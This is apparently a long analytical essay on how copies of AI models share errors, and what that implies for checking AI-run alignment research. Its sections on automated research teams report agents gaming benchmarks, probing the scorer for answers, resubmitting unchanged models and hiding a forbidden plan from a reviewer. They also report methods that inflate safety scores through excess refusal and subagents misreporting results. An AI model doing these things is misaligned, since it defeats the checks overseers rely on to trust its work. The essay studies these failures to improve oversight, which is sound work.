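The 0.68 used earlier is an average for four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. In tests by Begin and colleagues, these models chose between one right and one wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The correlation ranged from 0.59 between copies of Llama 3.1 to 0.83 between copies of Mistral. When copies of Llama traded in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 66% to 70% of the time, whether it had five traders or 40, compared with 70% for a single copy.

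The correlation also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered r from 0.85 to 0.54 and reduced accuracy by only about two points.

Much of the correlation seems to come from preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this stage. They found that r rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with eight billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. According to the team, preference training concentrates a model's answers on the one that raters favour most, so copies that used to give a range of answers now give the same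 one. Bowkis and his co-authors had expected shared training to make copies alike in roughly this way.

Larger and newer models also tend to repeat their mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3, to follow tangled paths in 300 images and name eight colours in order. Each model did this three times. Agreement between a model's runs on which images it got right ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, even though a great many wrong sequences were possible.

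*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, is closer to the case of copies with different tasks, because it asks each question twice with different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. For other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 for Mistral to 10.7 for Gemini. The paper concludes that most errors come from false beliefs, not chance. However, a model with no false beliefs could produce such ratios. If it guessed on a tenth of the questions, with a 50% chance of error, and had a 1% chance of error on the rest, the ratio would be about 12.

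Consistency can therefore mislead a reviewer who treats agreement between runs as a sign of quality. In 8,000 runs of four models, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents which took similar steps each time were usually right, except on hard questions. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and the automatic grader marked 52 of them wrong. The grader was mistaken in about 30% of those 52, where the model had given a correct answer in different words. That leaves roughly 36 consistent failures out of the 61 cases.

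### When variation between runs dominates

The main evidence that copies err in different ways comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split a model's error on each question into bias, which remains after averaging many runs, and variance, which changes from run to run:

error = bias² + variance

The measure is the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, where a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes cancel out when its answers are averaged.

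They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, mostly with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, longer runs also varied more than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate. This is good news for delegating research, which takes many steps, because copies may be less likely to fail in the same way on longer tasks.

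Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the variance share stayed the same or rose, and the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also found that when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. This makes their main result less reassuring for a large fleet. As with the 10,000 estimates of an honesty score, a bias too small to notice in one copy can make up nearly all the error left in the average.

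The experiments also used tasks with clear targets, where the team saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that where such a mismatch exists, bias will dominate as models improve. A mismatch is a real possibility in alignment research, because people can't reliably tell good work from bad when they train the agents.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's term for the variance share, "incoherence", made it sound as if capable models would be bad at pursuing goals. The paper's authors agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. This narrower meaning is what matters for correlated errors. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the authors, accepted that the results on model size were complex but called the relationship with task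 length "extremely robust".

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that relationship. On many questions, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model does the reasoning. The questions would then be the reason longer runs vary more. If this is right, the finding still holds for exam questions, but there is less reason to expect it in research.

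The research dates from summer 2025, according to Anthropic's summary, so the models are now old. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) seems to contradict that research. It reports that when repeated runs of a model were wrong, they often all gave the same wrong answer, and that larger models did this more often.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 40%. Its wrong answers are as concentrated as possible, yet if Hägele's formula uses squared differences, most of its error (0.48 out of 0.8) counts as variation between runs. A majority vote of 10,000 such copies would give the right answer, but if a company gave each copy its own experiment, about 4,000 of them would make the same mistake.

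### Models from different developers

If copies are too alike to check each other, companies could use other models. Measuring how alike two models are takes some care, because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

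Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that have the same accuracies as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The table shows why correcting for expected agreement matters, using two models that agree on 90% of four-option questions.

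| Accuracy of each model | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.85 |
| 70% | 52% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.46 |
| 95% | 90% | about 0 |

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the finding about preference training.

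*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and applied it to more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

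Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture agreed more, but on Helm, accuracy mattered more than origin. A shared developer added about two percentage points to the agreement rate, while agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So a company that replaces its copies with a competitor's best model may gain less independence than it expects, because the best models make the most similar errors.

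The same seems to be true of forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The events had already happened, so the models might have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and extremely confident. Excluding those questions only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

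These correlations don't necessarily reflect shared mistakes. If an event with a true probability of 30% happens, two perfect forecasters will both be 70 points too low, so their errors will coincide although neither has made a mistake. This can't explain all of the correlation, because the Metaculus community's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the models. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, and some of the gap may be due to different questions.

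Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model in a group is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all 15 were wrong on the same questions about 3% of the time, far more often than a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted. Keeping only one model per developer didn't close the gap. The estimate is rough, because on the harder of the two sets of questions it rests on six shared failures out of 200 questions.

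*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The study attributes the vote's lower score to correlated errors, but including weaker models would also have lowered it. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, though nobody could have known which one without the answer key.

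Some pairs of models are more independent than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify the more independent pairs in advance. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed each pair's responses, first separately and then together. Compressing two texts together saves space if they share patterns. Tieman and Markou repeated the process with the characters scrambled to exclude similarities that come only from using the same characters equally often.

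On each of ten separate benchmarks, pairs of models whose texts shared fewer patterns also made fewer of the same mistakes. Excess agreement on errors was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance. Differences in the meaning of the responses predicted this excess much less well. The pairs most similar in meaning had almost the same excess as the least similar. The link between differences in patterns and shared mistakes is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22, so a company could use the method to help choose between possible reviewers, but not to certify that any two are independent.

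### Models that mark each other's work

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the small Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 41% against 51%.

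Across all the judges, the average correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Much of this arose because more accurate models both earned higher marks and were more similar to the judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be highest for small judges. Judges therefore favour models similar to themselves, even ones from other developers.

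Kim and colleagues used a judge's own answers as the answer key, which shows how the bias arises. The judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer to any question it gets wrong itself. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own developer, and underrated stronger ones. A copy that always gave the same answers as the model it was marking would give that model a score of 100%, however many answers were wrong.

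Similarity also reduces what one model can learn from another. In Goel and colleagues' tests of weak-to-strong generalisation, strong models improved more when the weaker models training them made different mistakes. This matters for automated researchers because developers may use one generation of models to train the next.

### Hard questions, faulty answer keys and different prompts

These figures reflect shared difficulty as well as shared defects. Some questions are hard for everyone, so any group of models or people will tend to fail on them together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well copies work out what their teammates know or want. Three copies were all wrong much more often than independent models would have been, but most of the excess came from shared difficulty. A calculation based only on task difficulty and the model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 3.8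 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Using different models removed the part of the excess specific to one model, but not the part due to difficulty.

On other tasks, adjusting for difficulty makes less difference. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 within a cluster of eight frontier models over 62 tasks, which fell only to 0.84 after this adjustment. Whether models fail together because the tasks are hard or because the models are similar hardly matters to a company that uses only copies, since its copies will fail together either way, but it matters a great deal when the company decides whether another model or a human reviewer would catch the mistake.

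Faulty answer keys also make models' errors look more alike, since good models will all give the right answer and the key will mark them all wrong. The problem gets worse as models improve. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, those questions make up at most 7.5% of the errors of a model that seems to fail on 40%, but up to 30% of the errors of a model that seems to fail on 10%. This could partly explain why more accurate models seem to make more similar errors. If all the models in a pool are marked wrong on the same 3% of questions, a key with that error rate could even account for all of those joint failures.

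In the estimation study, at least, faulty answer keys were not the main cause of the shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error by about the same percentage. The average errors of two different models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 when the study limited the influence of extreme values. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family.

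Multiple-choice questions can exaggerate agreement too. With two options, as in the TruthfulQA tests, any two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Researchers can go wrong in many more ways. The estimates and the colour sequences show that models also repeat each other's errors, or their own, when they aren't choosing from a list. But even these tasks have one correct answer that everyone accepts, unlike deciding whether a test for scheming means anything.

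Copies in a research fleet also have different prompts and memories, which should make their errors less alike. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Mixing Llama with Qwen2.5 brought it down to 0.40, so on this test assigning roles worked almost as well as adding a second model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that a shared prompt can also link errors across questions. When a model answered each question independently, failing one did not detectably predict which others it would fail. Such links appeared when all the questions in one pass used the same worked examples or the same random seed. A company that gives every copy the same instructions may therefore add a source of shared error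 to those already in the weights.

It is unknown how much long-lasting memories would make copies differ. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools, memory or contact with other agents, and point out that any of these could increase or reduce the differences between the models.

Even if all these problems mean the true correlation is much lower than estimated, the copies in a large fleet still wouldn't be independent. At a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 copies judging one question are equivalent to only about ten independent judges. Whether the true correlation is close enough to zero therefore matters more than whether it is 0.3 or 0.7.

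None of these studies measured error correlation on alignment research itself, and no other published study seems to have done so. Researchers could plant errors in a collection of papers, as Bowkis and his co-authors suggest, then give the collection to 100 copies and record which errors each one finds. If every copy misses the same five errors out of 20, the copies share a blind spot, but if each misses a different five, a second reviewer would help. Human experts would need to review the same papers to show which errors are hard for everyone.

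## Whether research by many copies exposes its shared errors

Research can expose mistakes in ways that an exam cannot. An experiment can fail, a method can stop working on new data, and a colleague can object. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which teams of Claude copies did alignment research on problems that had a score, and a group based mainly at Princeton tested agents on research questions that had none. These studies give some idea of which shared errors research exposes, and how.

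### Two teams with a score

In the first of these studies, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel on a problem in weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model predicted, imperfectly, which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the copies had to use its predictions to train a model eight times larger. The copies recovered 0.97 of the performance gap, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers, both authors of the study, who had spent seven days tuning four published methods. The copies worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

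The comparison somewhat overstates the copies' performance because they could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods, applied them to small open models and tested the resulting models on three to five benchmarks. In all, they proposed 1,601 methods.

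A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a result from 60% to 80% would close half the gap. The copies tried to increase the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if the result on any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96%, for reward hacking.

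These gains extended to benchmarks that the copies had never seen, where the top method beat the untrained model on all ten problems. Chen and colleagues then ran audits in which another Claude model invented new scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour, and the trained models did better in nearly all of the audits. The best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted ideas. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the copies' best method was chosen from roughly 150.

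### Convergence on a few ideas

When all nine copies in the April study started from the same prompt, they soon converged on a few kinds of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues gave each copy in a second team of nine a different, deliberately vague research direction. This team's ideas stayed more varied, and it improved faster and reached a higher score.

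Asking Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas beforehand worked much worse, partly because the pool leaned towards self-training too. Further rounds of sampling, verification and debate reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Claude probably also did the verifying and debating, in which case its copies only partly corrected a preference they shared.

The August teams converged even more. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published literature, where one approach usually dominates. The five copies on each team had the same weights and also used the same survey of that literature, which four other Claude agents had written before the team started.

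When most copies choose the same method, they aren't necessarily making a mistake, since it may be the best one. On two problems, jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the copies switched to preference optimisation about halfway through because it scored better. Comparing scores can correct a shared habit, but only if some copy tries an alternative.

The August study also tested whether different starting points help. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose five copies all started from the same human idea, and seven whose copies each started from a different one. They sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy, which is 3 bits if a team uses all eight equally and 0 if it uses only one. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to using about 3.7 families equally, compared with 1.5 bits for teams with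 one shared idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families, and those without a human idea finished slightly ahead. Across the ten problems, broader exploration wasn't associated with higher scores.

The two studies' results may differ because the April copies received vague directions and had to find their own ideas within them, while the August copies received complete proposals, which they could abandon after a fair try. The April result comes from only one team of each kind, so the August evidence against a benefit is stronger.

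Neither comparison settles whether variety exposes errors, because both judge variety by the score that the copies were optimising. In a more informative August experiment, Chen and colleagues repeated the work on sycophancy and power-seeking, but let a copy try a method only if another Claude model found it surprising. On power-seeking, the new winner scored about the same as the old one on the benchmarks but was far safer in the audits. On sycophancy, the new winner scored higher on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

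In both studies, the copies posted their results and code to a shared forum, which can spread errors as well as good ideas. If one copy posts code that mislabels some of its training data and gets a high score by luck, the others may build on it. But when Chen and colleagues removed the forum from the sycophancy problem, the best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. A company that isolates its copies to keep their errors independent may therefore make slower progress.

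But each of those figures comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than those figures do. In the same series of tests, a team without internet access, but with a stored literature survey, reached 29.4%, about six points more than the team with everything. Lacking internet access probably didn't help, so a six-point difference could easily be luck.

### Errors that raise the score

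A benchmark can hide errors that raise the score, even though it exposes those that lower it. In the April study, the copies found shortcuts on two other tasks, judging mathematical answers and judging computer programs. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematical problem was often correct. They also grouped the programs by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more mistakes. Sometimes they ran the programs to see whether the code worked. These shortcuts let them score well without learning how to train a strong model from a weak teacher.

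Some copies extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the copies found new ones.

A common safeguard is to hold back test questions that differ from the ones used in training. Wen and colleagues did this, but methods based on patterns in the data still passed, presumably because the new questions contained the same patterns. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets. When they tried two ideas from the chat task on the other two tasks, one worked on both. The other failed on programs because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much weaker there.

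They also tried one of the best ideas in Anthropic's own training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial judgements of which replies were more helpful were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those judgements poorly, and that the idea might work with a better implementation. If so, the trial is weak evidence against the idea itself, but it does show that a high score on small models is a poor guide to results in production.

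Using several benchmarks at once makes shortcuts harder. To find out how much, Chen and colleagues had a team optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark, and on a third it did worse than no training (−11.9%).

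Chen and colleagues then set three teams of eight copies to work on defending against jailbreaks, with a different benchmark for each team. All three teams improved on their own benchmark but, on average, barely improved on the others. Some copies found that a model looks safer if it refuses more requests, including harmless ones. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. The same shortcut appeared when twelve copies spent a week working on a model with 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues rejected 73 methods from that run, 69 of which made the model refuse too much. They caught the shortcut because they had foreseen it and built a test for it.

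They also looked for cheating, using Claude models to read the copies' work and written reasoning, and confirmed it for 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, a copy had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. If a method's true score is 70% and chance typically moves the measured score by 3 points, the best of 100 attempts will be about 77%. In other cases, copies imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem, and none was a method that the study reported as its best. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that other Claude models recognised, and those monitors may share the copies' blind spots.

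### Ten falls that each passed

The August study also contains a good example of an error that is easy to miss in any one result. Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, because a training method is less useful if it makes a model safer but worse at other tasks. The instruction test had 200 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

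For each model, they calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the sample. A method failed only if the trained model's interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 prompts, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points for the method to fail.

The instruction-following score fell in all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All ten passed.

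The check was lenient even for a single method. Suppose a model follows 70% of the prompts before training and 60% afterwards. The two intervals run from about 64% to 76% and from about 53% to 67%, so they overlap and the method passes. But the standard error of each score, the typical size of its chance error, is 3.2 points before training and 3.5 after. The standard error of the difference is

√(3.2² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.7 points

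A fall of 10 points is 2.1 times that, which most researchers would call statistically significant. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ten results together are more telling than any one of them. If training had no effect on following instructions, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability that all ten fell would be

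(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

This figure overstates the evidence because the ten tests were not independent. All of them used the same 200 prompts, which might include many requirements that almost any extra training disturbs. The ten problems also involved only five models. Three problems used Qwen3.5-2B, so if that model had a lucky score before training, all three of its trained versions would seem to have got worse. Counting each model as one test gives (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Such a pattern could also have appeared in any of three capability tests, which makes finding one by chance up to three times as likely.

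But counting the falls ignores their size. A better check would average all ten changes and allow for the correlation between them, using the same effective number as for copies that judge one question. The table assumes a standard error of 4.7 points for each change and a conventional 95% threshold.

| Correlation between the ten changes | Effective number of tests | Smallest average fall that the check would flag |
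|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.9 points |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.9 points |

The actual average was more than 4.7 points, because five of the falls were at least 9.5 points. If the other five averaged 5 points, the overall average was above 7, and the check would flag it even at a correlation of 0.5. Researchers could then test only the ten reported methods on 2,000 new prompts to reduce the standard error of each change to about 1.5 points.

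General knowledge stayed level or improved with eight of the ten methods, and arithmetic with seven, so the models did not get worse at everything. The cause of the fall in instruction-following is unknown. It may be a side effect shared by the copies' favourite methods, or one that most short training runs on small models would have.

Chen and colleagues reported the pattern themselves. They write in an appendix that their check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged", but their conclusion says the methods preserve general capabilities. A reader who saw only that conclusion, or only the ten passes, would not know that any scores had fallen. An automated system that kept each verdict and discarded the scores would also lose this evidence.

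### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no benchmark can settle. They obtained the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked original authors to review the agent's work. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by editing its weights. The other was how to detect, before the correct answers are known, that a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running Claude, and could delegate work to subagents.

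The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the human authors' early ones, but gave up on the most ambitious after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of the kind it had been asked to find would work. The paper's reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

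If copies share a habit of choosing convenient data, that is worrying for alignment research. Suppose each small test has a 20% chance of revealing a fault in a model. Ten independent tests would all miss it only about 11% of the time. But if ten copies all choose the same kind of convenient data, and the fault never appears in such data, all ten will miss it and report finding nothing.

Each agent could send its finished paper to a subagent that acted as a referee and saw only the paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, the referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later thought decisive. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. So the faults were not strictly blind spots, because the copies could see them.

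Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the referee's judgement was. Both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have done equally well. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

Other checks worked better. After one negative review, the agent studying personality ran the stronger experiments the referee had demanded, and one of them overturned the agent's main claim. The other agent found a statistical error when a second model seemed to reverse its result. Subagents misreported results five times, and the lead agents, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. In these cases the agents could compare a claim with something definite, such as a rival method or the original data.

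Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did better in finding a real dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and reported a negative result. In this one run, a different developer's model made much the same mistake.

The evidence is thin. It comes from five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers have published the reviews so that others can judge them. The finding that agents handle the engineering well but miss the larger problem might not hold for newer models.

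### Which checks need a benchmark

Across the three studies, how an error came to light largely determines whether the same check would work on research that has no benchmark.

| Error | What exposed it | Would the check work without a benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting patterns in the data | People examined how the methods worked | Partly, as long as people can still follow the methods |
| Making a model refuse too much | A separate test of harmless requests | Only if somebody foresees the side effect and can measure it |
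| Weakening instruction-following | People compared ten results side by side | Yes, if the results are in comparable units |
| Misreporting an experiment | The lead agent went back to the results | Yes |
| Dropping good ideas after weak tests | Experts who had spent months on the same question | Yes, but few such experts are available |

The last row matters most for delegating research. Copies can check one another's arithmetic and reports without a benchmark, but in these trials it took human experts to judge which faults were decisive. An overall safety assessment depends heavily on the same kind of judgement.

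One experiment in the August study closely resembled the plan to have a current model help align its successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the 65% was measured with the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to satisfy, and it covers only ten known failures.

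Chen and colleagues name unknown failures as the first way such a programme could go wrong, because without a benchmark the copies have nothing to optimise. They suggest training a model on failures from earlier generations to forecast new ones. Researchers could test this forecaster on generations whose failures they already know, but if the next model fails in a new way, the forecaster will have no example to learn from.

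## Whether independent checks can be had

A company worried about shared errors could ask more copies to review the work. Suppose each review catches 30% of the errors. If the reviews are independent, then after twenty of them only about 0.08% of the errors (0.7²⁰) survive.

Now suppose that 40% of the errors are invisible to every copy, and that each review catches half of the rest. One review still catches 30% of all errors, but twenty reviews catch only 60%, since they find nearly all the visible errors and none of the others.

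| Reviews | Errors caught if reviews are independent | Errors caught if 40% are invisible to every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 60% |

The success rate of a single review doesn't reveal which column applies. Comparing what different copies find can also mislead. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch have marks. Reviewers can estimate the number of errors the same way. If one finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the total should be about *a* · *b* / *c*. Suppose there are 100 errors, 40 of them invisible to every copy. Two copies find about 30 each and have 15 in common, so the estimate is 60. Together they have found 45, so the company would conclude that 15 errors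 remain, when 55 do.

To get past the ceiling, the company needs a check that doesn't share the copies' blind spot.

### Another run or another prompt

The easiest second check is to run the same model again in a new session. This reduces random errors, which a copy may catch on one reading and miss on the next. It also removes the influence of the conversation that produced the work, but the weights and training are the same.

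Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. He ran the general-purpose models on the papers three times and found that the repeat runs caught no new errors. He did not change the temperature setting, so runs at a higher temperature might have caught more.

Reviewing in a fresh session seems better than reviewing a second time in the original one. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts. Reviews were measured by F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh-session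 score.

Different prompts can remove errors that come from shared instructions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Some prompts just stated the task, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and others asked for an unconventional solution. They combined five programs by majority vote and measured how much this improved reliability. Voting achieved 44% of the gain expected from independent failures when the prompts differed and 42% when they were the same. When all five programs came from one model, it achieved 24%.

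Assigned roles did more to make the errors of Llama copies differ on questions about misconceptions, and Anthropic's two studies had conflicting results on whether assigned research directions help. Varying the prompts is so easy that a company might as well do it, but it shouldn't count the results as independent.

### Programs by separate authors

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer running their programs acts on the output that most of them produce. The method was supposed to protect against mistakes in any one program, but it assumes that separate teams make different mistakes.

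In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. They then ran every program on one million random tests.

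The programs were very reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its results. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

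Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments had produced few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in about 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that the UCLA experiments had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had tested this and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

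They also pointed out that one UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Companies face a similar tradeoff when they write instructions for research copies, because detailed instructions may prevent individual mistakes but also make the copies more alike.

Voting made the system much safer in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 tests per million, compared with 700 for a single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one test per million, so a safety calculation that assumed independence would have understated the risk about fortyfold.

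In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million main tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115.

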